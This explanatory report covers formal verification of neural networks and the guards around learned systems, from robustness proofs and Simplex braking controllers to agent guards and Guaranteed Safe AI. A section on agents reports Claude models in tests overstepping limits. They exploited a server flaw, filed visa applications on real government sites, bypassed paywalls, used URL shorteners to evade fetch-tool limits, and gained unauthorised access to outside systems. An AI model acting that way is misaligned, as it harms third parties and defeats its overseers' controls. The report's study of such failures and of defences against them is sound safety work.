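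Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108 queries, and the organisers recorded no errors. Its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. If other tools would have exposed every false proof, 1,947 proofs without an error would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most about one in 650 of its proofs on similar queries is false. The true rate could be higher, because some errors probably go unnoticed.

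Some of the competing tools use statistics. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave two wrong answers, both about networks that generate images.

### A guarantee obtained by sampling

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it comes with a theorem about what the samples establish. The developer adds random noise to every pixel of an image, runs the network on many noisy copies, and uses the label that gets the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change to the image smaller than

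$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winning label. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ is the same probability for the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The runner-up's probability can be at most $1 - p_A$, which leads to the simpler bound in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020). For noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, it gives

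$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = 0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$$

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from the others, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. If 99% of the copies get the winning label, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 1.16. The winning label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Since a network could have this boundary, nobody can certify a larger distance from the probabilities alone.

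A distance of 1.16 allows only small changes to the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, each value can change by less than a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Adding more noise would increase the guaranteed distance if $p_A$ stayed the same, but $p_A$ would fall because the network would have to recognise pedestrians in noisier images.

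The theorem is exact, but a developer can only estimate $p_A$. If 299 noisy copies all get the label "pedestrian", the zero-failure bound gives a $p_A$ of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. If 30,000 copies all get that label, the bound rises to 0.9999, but the certified distance rises only from 1.16 to 1.86. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) therefore describes images within the certified distance as "statistically proved" to keep their label. A developer who certifies 1,000 images, each at 95% confidence, should allow for up to about 50 wrong certificates.

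This sampling avoids most of the problems that make road tests misleading. The tester generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly, the samples are independent, and a program can compare two labels without error. However, the guarantee covers only the voting system, so a car would have to take a vote for every decision. At ten decisions a second and 299 copies for each, it would run its network 2,990 times a second. Near the edge of the certified distance, the true vote may be 51 to 49, so a finite number of copies can pick the wrong label.

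### When a verified network is not the one in use

A verifier usually analyses a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic and rounds after almost every step. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate a proof. They took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust around certain images and found nearby images that changed the label. They also constructed networks that made a different kind of verifier give wrong results.

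More careful rounding in the verifier fixes only part of the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding the exact mathematical result and bounding what a particular computer will output. They built networks in which the two differ completely. One used a neuron that computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so the result is 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The researchers connected this neuron to the rest of a network that reads handwritten digits, so that one of the two values switched the labels. The network read 98.11% of the test digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

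The order of addition can have the same effect. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ is 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ is 1. Software libraries and processors add long sums in different orders, and the order can depend on how many images the computer processes at once. On one graphics processor, a network of this kind classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

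Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest network, but all missed it in the hardest one and in the network that reacted to precision. (The hardest network never misbehaved in the environments the researchers tried, although it would with a different order of addition.)

These faults were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks differ from their verified versions. In a network without planted faults, rounding probably matters only when two labels are nearly tied. A company that uses somebody else's network has more reason to worry. So does a developer who verifies a network in 64-bit arithmetic but installs it on a car's chip at lower precision, because the proof is about a different network.

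*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference an "implementation gap". A developer can close it by fixing the hardware, the precision and the order of every addition in advance, and having the verifier follow them exactly. Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 C programs for testing such verifiers. The programs range from single functions to whole networks, and each has a known correct answer.

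The competition's referees also have to account for rounding. In 2026 they ran each counterexample in one fixed software environment. If its output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, they gave full points both to the tool that found the counterexample and to any tool that reported a proof of the same property.

### What a robustness proof covers

Suppose a developer has proved that the braking car's detector is robust around each of 10,000 recorded street images, for changes of up to one brightness level in every pixel. These proofs almost certainly won't cover the new images the car's camera takes, because sensor noise alone usually changes some pixel by more than one level.

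The verifier's results on these images support a statistical claim. If the images were a random sample of what the car sees, and the verifier succeeded for 66% of them, it would probably succeed for about 66% of new images. Like any other test result, that conclusion depends on the recordings matching real driving.

The proved regions can be very small. In one set of competition queries about indoor robot cameras, the camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 mm, and the best tools proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 cases. At 15 m/s, the braking car travels 1.5 m between decisions, which is 150,000 times as far as a 0.01 mm camera movement.

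Robustness doesn't require the label to be right either. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will also miss that pedestrian in every similar image. The 66% figure from the specially trained networks avoids this by counting only correctly labelled images.

Some developers replace the pixel region with ranges of more meaningful quantities, such as distance. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a second network generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. The verifier treats both networks as one and checks whether the distance that the first network estimates from the picture stays close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12. Such a proof can cover a range of distances and surroundings, but only for pictures that the generator can produce.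 The generator is therefore part of the world model, and somebody has to test whether its pictures resemble real ones.

Proofs are most useful for small networks with physical inputs. Another benchmark contains networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe from every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. If the braking car used a small network to choose the brake pressure from distance and speed, a verifier could probably check every combination within the operating conditions. The detector that supplies the distance is much harder to verify, which is one reason to put a provable guard around it.

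### Large language models

Current large language models have up to trillions of parameters, thousands of times as many as VGG-16. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and three attention heads. Their developers had also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one, following earlier work on proofs about transformers.

Another obstacle, besides size, is that text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change. One benchmark, safeNLP, starts with sentences such as questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot. Its developers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier then checked whether a network with about 4,000 parameters puts every point in the box in the right class. Of 1,080 boxes, the best tools proved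 this for 418 and found counterexamples in 662. However, a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that converts the sentences.

Other researchers prove facts about a transformer's internal workings, such as attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend observations about attention from one input to a bounded region around it. For example, they can certify which words receive the most attention throughout the region. These proofs may help people explain a model, but they don't limit what the model writes.

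Compact proofs address a more useful property, the model's accuracy over all its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies them to very small transformers that find the largest number in a list. With lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a developer could run the model on all 16.8 million lists, which would be a proof by exhaustion. If researchers have worked out that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it, they can instead check, for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, how much the smaller number could reduce the model's attention to the larger. Adding up the worst cases gives a lower bound on the accuracy over all lists.

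*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation only makes the bound weaker or the calculation longer, so the method also measures how good the explanation is.

The main difficulty is accounting for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that these parts all shift the answer in the worst direction at once. In a model with many components, these worst-case effects add up until the bound is too loose to be useful. The 2024 paper suggests replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof.

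Researchers have since proved useful bounds for models that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proving such bounds for larger models is that people have written the proofs by hand. The paper explores deriving them from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's internal values as combinations of features shared across layers.

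Even an automatic method would need a definition of the right answer for every input. That definition is easy to write for finding the largest number in a list, but not for giving a safe reply to a medical question.

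## Limiting an unproven model with a proven guard

Nobody can yet prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian in a car's camera images, but engineers can prove some things about the whole car without that proof. They can add a guard, a simpler component that checks or overrides a learned component's actions while the system runs. If they prove the guard correct, the car can be safe whatever the network decides, provided that the guard's information about the road is right.

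### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has two controllers. The advanced one normally runs the system because it performs better, although nobody has proved anything about it. Engineers have proved that the simple one keeps the system safe if it takes over in time. A switch selects which controller is in charge. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which combined a sophisticated flight controller with a backup based on the older 747's control laws.

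Suppose that a neural network now drives the braking car and chooses its speed. The simple controller does only one thing, which is to brake fully until the car stops. At speed $v$ it needs

$$d(v) = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{15} \text{ metres}$$

or 22.5 m at 15 m/s. A situation is recoverable if the nearest pedestrian in the car's path is at least $d(v)$ away. Ten times a second, the switch goes through three steps:

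1. Read the car's speed and the distance to the pedestrian.
2. Work out every situation the car could be in by the next check if the network stayed in charge.
3. Leave the network in charge if all those situations are recoverable, and otherwise hand over to the simple controller.

Like the proof about the loop, this proof uses an invariant. The invariant is that, at every check, the car is either in a recoverable situation or already braking from one. This is true when the car sets off from rest on a clear road, and the switch keeps it true by handing over while the situation is still recoverable. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a developer can retrain or replace the network without repeating it.

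The 0.5-second reaction time already includes the wait for the next check. If the car is travelling at a steady 15 m/s, the switch therefore has to act when the pedestrian is 22.5 m away. If the distance sensor can overestimate by 2 m, the switch has to act at a reading of 24.5 m. If the sensor can also underestimate by 2 m, the car will sometimes brake when the pedestrian is 26.5 m away.

For more complicated systems, engineers may not be able to work out the recoverable region in advance. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends black-box Simplex, which checks recoverability while the system runs. Before each step, it predicts what would happen if the advanced controller took its next action and the backup then took over. If the predicted outcome is safe, it allows the action. The check only has to look a short way ahead, however long the journey is.

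### When the world model is wrong

The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s² or more. On a very wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs

$$7.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 4} = 35.6 \text{ metres}$$

but the guard still waits for a reading of 24.5 m. The car then hits the pedestrian at up to 10.2 m/s, or 37 km/h. The theorem remains true of dry roads, and every line of the guard's code does what the engineers proved. The error is in the world model.

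Engineers could assume the worst road in the model and move the trigger to 37.6 m. Alternatively, the guard could check its own assumption, for example by measuring wheel slip, and limit the car to 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) whenever the road might be wet. At that speed the car can stop within 22.5 m even if it brakes at only 4 m/s². The second option restricts the car less in dry weather, but it adds the slip measurement to the trusted base.

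Besides friction, the calculation assumes that the pedestrian is standing still. Someone walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop, so the trigger distance would have to be 28.25 m. If someone steps out 10 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once, so the theorem must also assume that nobody does.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) recommends the same approach for laboratories in which AI plans the experiments. Engineers would verify the equipment that limits the consequences of a bad plan, but not the planner itself. The paper also recommends developing better formal models of chemical reactions and biological systems, because a guard on a reactor can be no better than its model of the reaction.

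### Shields for learned policies

A shield is a guard for a system that learns by trial and error. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute one automatically from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. Unlike Simplex, which hands control to a different controller, a shield can correct a single action and leave the learner in control.

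In a small example, a car moves 0 to 3 whole cells per step. Before each step it can raise or lower its speed by one, or keep it. The gap is how many cells ahead an obstacle is. The program first removes every state in which the car has hit the obstacle. It then removes every state from which every available action leads to a removed state, and repeats this until it finds no more to remove. At speed 3 and a gap of 2, for instance, even slowing down moves the car 2 cells, into the obstacle. At speed 3 and a gap of 3, slowing down leads to speed 2 and a gap of 1, which the program has already removed.

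From the states that remain, the shield can tell which actions to allow. At speed 2 the rules are as follows:

| Action | Cells moved | Smallest gap at which the shield allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay at 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Slow down to 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a gap of 5, the learner may stay at speed 2 or slow down, but not speed up. If the obstacle could also move, the program would treat it as an opponent and remove every state from which the obstacle could force a collision.

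The calculation goes through the states, so it only works for coarse models. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each give $10^{20}$ states. The coarser the model, the more often the shield has to forbid actions that are in fact safe.

### Blocked actions and missing ones

A guard can prevent wrong actions much more easily than failures to act. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor limited to watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from what has happened so far, so to avoid stopping an acceptable run, it may intervene only when no continuation would be acceptable. A property is a safety property, by definition, if every violation reaches such a point. Such a monitor can enforce "never send the customer list to an outside address", but it can't enforce "eventually find the right diagnosis".

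A deadline turns the second requirement into a safety property, and a monitor can detect when the deadline is about to pass. But stopping the program then would produce no diagnosis, so the guard would have to supply the missing action itself. The braking guard can do so because full braking is a simple action that leads to a safe state. No simple controller can diagnose a patient, so a guard on a medical model can only withhold bad answers.

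A guard that only blocks actions can also cause the other kind of error. Take the detector that misses 1% of emergencies and brakes falsely 72 times per real emergency. Suppose that a guard lets the car brake hard only if a radar also reports an object, and that the radar confirms 97% of the pedestrians the detector finds and 1% of its false alarms. Then

$$\text{missed} = 1\% + 0.99 \times 3\% \approx 4\%, \qquad \text{false brakings} = 72 \times 1\% = 0.72$$

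per real emergency. The car now meets its limit on false braking and breaks its limit on misses, which was 1%. The guard's code may be provably correct and the system still worse for pedestrians.

Guards that intervene early have a different drawback. At 15 m/s, a guard that triggers at 24.5 m brakes 1.6 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian, and one that triggers at 37.6 m brakes 2.5 seconds before. In the extra 0.9 seconds, many people crossing the road would have left the car's path. Braking for them doesn't violate the must-not-brake requirement, because the path isn't clear, but it exposes the car behind to unnecessary hard braking.

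People also switch off guards that interfere with the main system, as Uber did with the Volvo emergency braking in its Tempe test car. With this risk in mind, the designers of Auto GCAS, which pulls US Air Force F-16s up when they are about to hit the ground, ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions.

### Guards that depend on learned perception

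The braking guard relies on the pedestrian's position. If it gets that position from the same camera network as the driving software, neither will detect a pedestrian whom the network misses. The 2 m margin covers errors in distance, but not a failure to detect the pedestrian.

The engineers can then prove that the car stops in time if the detector reports every pedestrian and never overestimates a distance by more than 2 m. They need statistical evidence that the detector meets this condition, which they can get from the zero-failure bound if they have enough recorded emergencies that resemble real driving. Even with this condition, the guard removes every failure caused by the driving network's decisions. It also narrows the testing to a condition that engineers can check on recordings, without waiting for emergencies on the road.

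A separate sensor for the guard is better, though it may miss some of the same pedestrians as the camera. Another option is for the car to brake unless a sensor confirms that the next 24.5 m are empty. An object that the sensor can't identify then stops the car. But the car's specification allows only one false braking per 720 million decisions, so the sensor can fail to confirm an empty road at most about once in 720 million checks, which few sensors are likely to achieve in heavy rain.

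### Guards for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Ordinary software carries out these calls, so engineers can build a guard into that software. Permissions determine which tools, files and websites the agent can reach. Action rules add conditions, for example that the agent may email only addresses the user has supplied. Both work even if the model ignores its instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, a more explicit instruction not to use the internet made Astra's attacks on outside targets rare but didn't end them, whereas a working block on the connection would have made them impossible.

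Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested such a guard in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which protects against instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes the untrusted material but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. A hidden instruction can change the text that the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. This is a form of non-interference. On a standard set of office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the guard, or about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

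Somebody has to write a guard's rules, and the guard lets through whatever the rules omit. AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun also presented in 2025, is a language for writing rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. It prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of tests with agents that run code. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules flagged only 71% of all hazardous actions.

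Researchers know more about guards than developers put into practice. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputers, and communication networks. They found that developers in all four fields had rarely combined formal verification with runtime monitoring.

### Unintended actions on real websites

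Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what can happen when a specification covers the task and leaves out the "no more". During tests and internal work, Claude had done four kinds of things that nobody intended:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
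- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests produced 20 visa applications on a US State Department website and a fabricated homicide report to authorities in Philadelphia. Nobody had processed the visa applications when they came to light.

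A rule against submitting forms would have stopped the visa applications, but it would also stop an agent whose task is to submit a form. "Sensitive", like "pedestrian", has no formal definition. A list of approved websites is a workable substitute, but it also blocks every legitimate site that isn't on it.

Engineers might instead try a frame condition that lets the agent read web pages but change nothing. Browsers fetch pages with GET requests and send data with other kinds, and by convention a GET request doesn't change anything on the server. A guard that allows only GET requests is easy to prove correct, but whether it keeps the agent from changing anything depends on every website following the convention, and some don't. That assumption is part of the world model, like the friction of the road.

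A rule is too narrow if it covers only the address that the agent supplies. A URL shortener, for example, provides a short address that redirects the browser to a longer one. If the guard checks the short address and then follows the redirect without a second check, the agent can reach a page that the rule was supposed to exclude. The guard has to check every address it contacts.

Anthropic took the blunter step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This prevents all four kinds of action on outside websites, but it also rules out any test that needs the live web.

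Isolating a model limits it only if the isolation is actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the open internet. A proof that the agent could not harm anyone outside the simulation would have been worthless, because it would have assumed there was no connection. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four cases because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

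In a separate evaluation by the UK institute, internet access was deliberately provided and the safeguards that Anthropic gives its released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). These were hacking exercises, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does suggest that such tests need a boundary outside the model.

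Anthropic has also built a guard that is itself a learned component. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a guard can recognise attempts for which nobody wrote a rule, but like any detector it misses some attempts and raises false alarms, each of which ends a legitimate task. Serious incidents are also rare. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found the same four serious incidents and no others as bad. A classifier that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would have ended about 12,000 legitimate tasks for each serious incident.

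The fixed boundary has a better record. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources in evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling (software that isolates a program from other systems). It found that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this design to very capable AI systems. The proposal has three components:

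- a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of each possible output
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable and may set a limit on their probability
- a verifier, which checks that an output meets the specification according to the world model

Together they form a gatekeeper. The AI system proposes a plan or a control program, and the gatekeeper lets that proposal act on the world only if the verifier accepts it. The braking guard is a tiny example, with $d(v)$ as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues have much larger systems in mind, such as AI that controls infrastructure.

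The best argument for the proposal is that nobody has to understand the AI system for the gatekeeper to work. Developers can't test a very capable system on every situation it will meet, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test, but neither problem affects the validity of a proof about its output. One world model and specification can also serve many AI systems, so the work of building them is shared, and outsiders can inspect both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires people to write them down.

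The world model has to be sound, meaning that the outcomes it allows include whatever actually happens, but it doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that puts the car's deceleration somewhere between 4 and 8 m/s² is sound for dry and wet roads, although it doesn't predict the deceleration on any particular road. Engineers call this an overapproximation. The verifier then has to reject any plan that would be dangerous at 4 m/s², even if the car would actually brake harder.

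The guarantee does not have to be absolute. A verifier might prove that a component will never exceed 15 °C, or only that the probability of exceeding 15 °C is at most 1%. A weaker method gives an estimate that would converge on a valid bound given enough computing time. Developers can also approve a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

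### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees will not be obtainable in the near term for the threats that matter most. Dickson first argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the lander would land. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk.

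Modelling is the next difficulty. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

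Even a perfect model needs data about its starting point. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have such data for a whole person.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that these objections assume precision is needed when soundness is enough. The braking guard supports this, since it needs a distance, a speed and a lower limit on friction, but no information about the pedestrian's cells. Supporters also propose narrower properties than the ones Dickson attacks. For example, one could prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens by using a way to recognise their sequences, without simulating a human body. However, this narrower proof wouldn't cover unlisted dangerous sequences, and new pathogens are a large part of the worry about AI and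 biology.

Dickson also says supporters claim they can guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme that funds this research, replies that the specification can allow some probability of harm. This is true of the 2024 paper, but it leaves the harder problem of obtaining the world model's probabilities. For rare events, these come from the same limited data as any other failure rate.

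The reply about soundness is weakest when the environment being modelled is people. One critic, in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that allows people to react to a message in any way is sound, but it implies that every message might lead to harm, so the gatekeeper has to block them all. Similarly, no car can be proved safe if other road users may do anything. A tighter model would have to rule out some reactions, and nobody knows how to show that it ruled out only impossible ones.

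The proposal includes a monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to a backup if they disagree. The monitor checks the model because the guarantee depends on it. For example, a car that detects its wheels slipping can slow down before it meets a pedestrian. Another objection from the same discussion is therefore less convincing. The critic calls the monitor excellent but "entirely pointless" if there really is a guarantee.

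A backup helps only while the situation is recoverable. The car can stop, and a chemical plant may be able to shut down, but nothing can unsend an email or a false police report. The gatekeeper has to be right about such actions before they happen.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications. AI has helped with proofs sooner than most people expected, writing millions of lines of them in 2026. The evidence on specifications is mixed, since the best AI model in Agarwal and colleagues' tests still got many of them wrong, even for small programs whose purpose was already clear. None of these results involved a model of the human body.

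The last objection is that someone who receives a proof about a machine can check the proof without knowing whether it describes the machine in front of them. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can't even inspect the hardware. Dickson concludes that physical guarantees would need intensive and continuous inspections. The programme's supporters accept that this problem is unsolved.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

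The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Under its initial plan, which was close to the 2024 paper's, teams would build tools for world models and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy grids. The results were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a gatekeeper.

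In November 2025 ARIA dropped the second part. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18 million meant for specialised training into tools. The programme also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Gatekeepers limit only those who choose to use them, so open availability weakens the case for them as a general defence.

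ARIA also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first area of application. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The plan still includes gatekeepers. Ammann describes physical systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, and a certificate covering the three together, which is the Simplex design.

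This history gives some support to both Dickson's critics and supporters. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, and it doesn't say that world models proved impossible to build. But it moved its money from physical systems to software, where a model can be nearly exact and where Dickson expected formal methods to be useful. Ammann points to a precedent in software, a US military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter.

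Keystone, one of the eight projects, applies the new direction to AI itself. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone's goal as verified software for running language models, so that one customer's queries can't leak to another customer on the same processor. The funding call's principle is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker examines whatever the AI produces.

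A 2026 survey by Sarma, Irving and colleagues asked formal-methods experts whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) put the same question up for public discussion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that proofs could remove whole classes of weaknesses that an AI agent might exploit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) treats formal methods as a possible source of "guaranteed boundaries" for AI in critical infrastructure.

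Verified infrastructure can control which systems an agent reaches, but not what the agent does with that access. An agent in a perfectly verified sandbox, with permission to use one government website, could still file a visa application there.

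## Combining proofs and test results into one claim

Safety limits are failure rates, such as one missed emergency in 100, whereas a proof gives a yes-or-no answer about a model. To use a proof as evidence that a system meets such a limit, an assessor has to express the remaining doubt as a probability.

### The probability that a proved program is imperfect

In 2000, Littlewood proposed a way to combine proofs and test results into one claim. A program is perfect if it never fails in its intended use, however long it runs. A correct program meets its written requirements, but it may still fail if those requirements are wrong. The program in Leveson's chemical reactor was correct by the programmers' reading of the requirement, but it wasn't perfect. If an assessor who has examined a proof is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the program's probability of imperfection is 1%.

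A given program either is perfect or isn't, so what does the 1% mean? Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same problem with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that would ever fail. Since a perfect program never fails,

$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{imperfect}) \le P(\text{imperfect})$$

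According to Rushby, doubt about a proved program has three main sources: the requirements may be wrong, the formal version may misstate them or leave out part of the system, and the proof tool may have accepted a false theorem. Non-specialists tend to worry most about the tool, but Rushby worries least about it and knows of no case where anyone relied on a false theorem from a major verification system. Wrong requirements seem to cause most failures of safety-critical systems, but Rushby leaves them out of the calculation because they would undermine the safety argument for the whole system. For a small, carefully checked program, Rushby thinks an assessor could justify probabilities of about $10^{-4}$ each for errors in the formal statements and gaps in what the proof covers, and $10^{-5}$ for the tool accepting a false theorem.

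Nobody has measured these probabilities. Researchers have found bugs in verified software, many of them at the edge of what the proofs covered. These bugs suggest that $10^{-4}$ is far too optimistic for a large program, though a guard of a few dozen lines deserves more confidence.

### A tested channel and a proved channel

Littlewood and Rushby use the probability of imperfection to assess their two-channel safety system. Channel A, the tested one, fails with probability $p_A$ per demand. Channel B, the simpler one with the proof, is imperfect with probability $p_B$. The system fails only if both channels do. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about B, which is that if it is imperfect at all, it fails every time A fails. Then

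$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B = 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$$

Multiplying failure rates was a mistake for the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested, because inputs that were hard for one program were often hard for the others. Perfection, however, is a property of a program across all inputs. B is either perfect or not before an input arrives, and A's failure on a hard input doesn't change that.

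That argument takes $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. A real assessor is unsure of both, and the doubts may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should trust B less as well, because B's developers may have misunderstood it in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes that would defeat both channels:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + p_A \times p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-5} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

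The value of $C$ comes from British nuclear practice, which recommends $10^{-5}$ as the lowest probability anyone should claim for common causes. The total therefore can't fall below $10^{-5}$, however reliable the channels are. If engineers improved both channels to $10^{-4}$, the product would fall a thousandfold to $10^{-8}$, but the total would only halve.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a bound that holds even if the assessor's doubts are connected. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", so an assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below $10^{-8}$.

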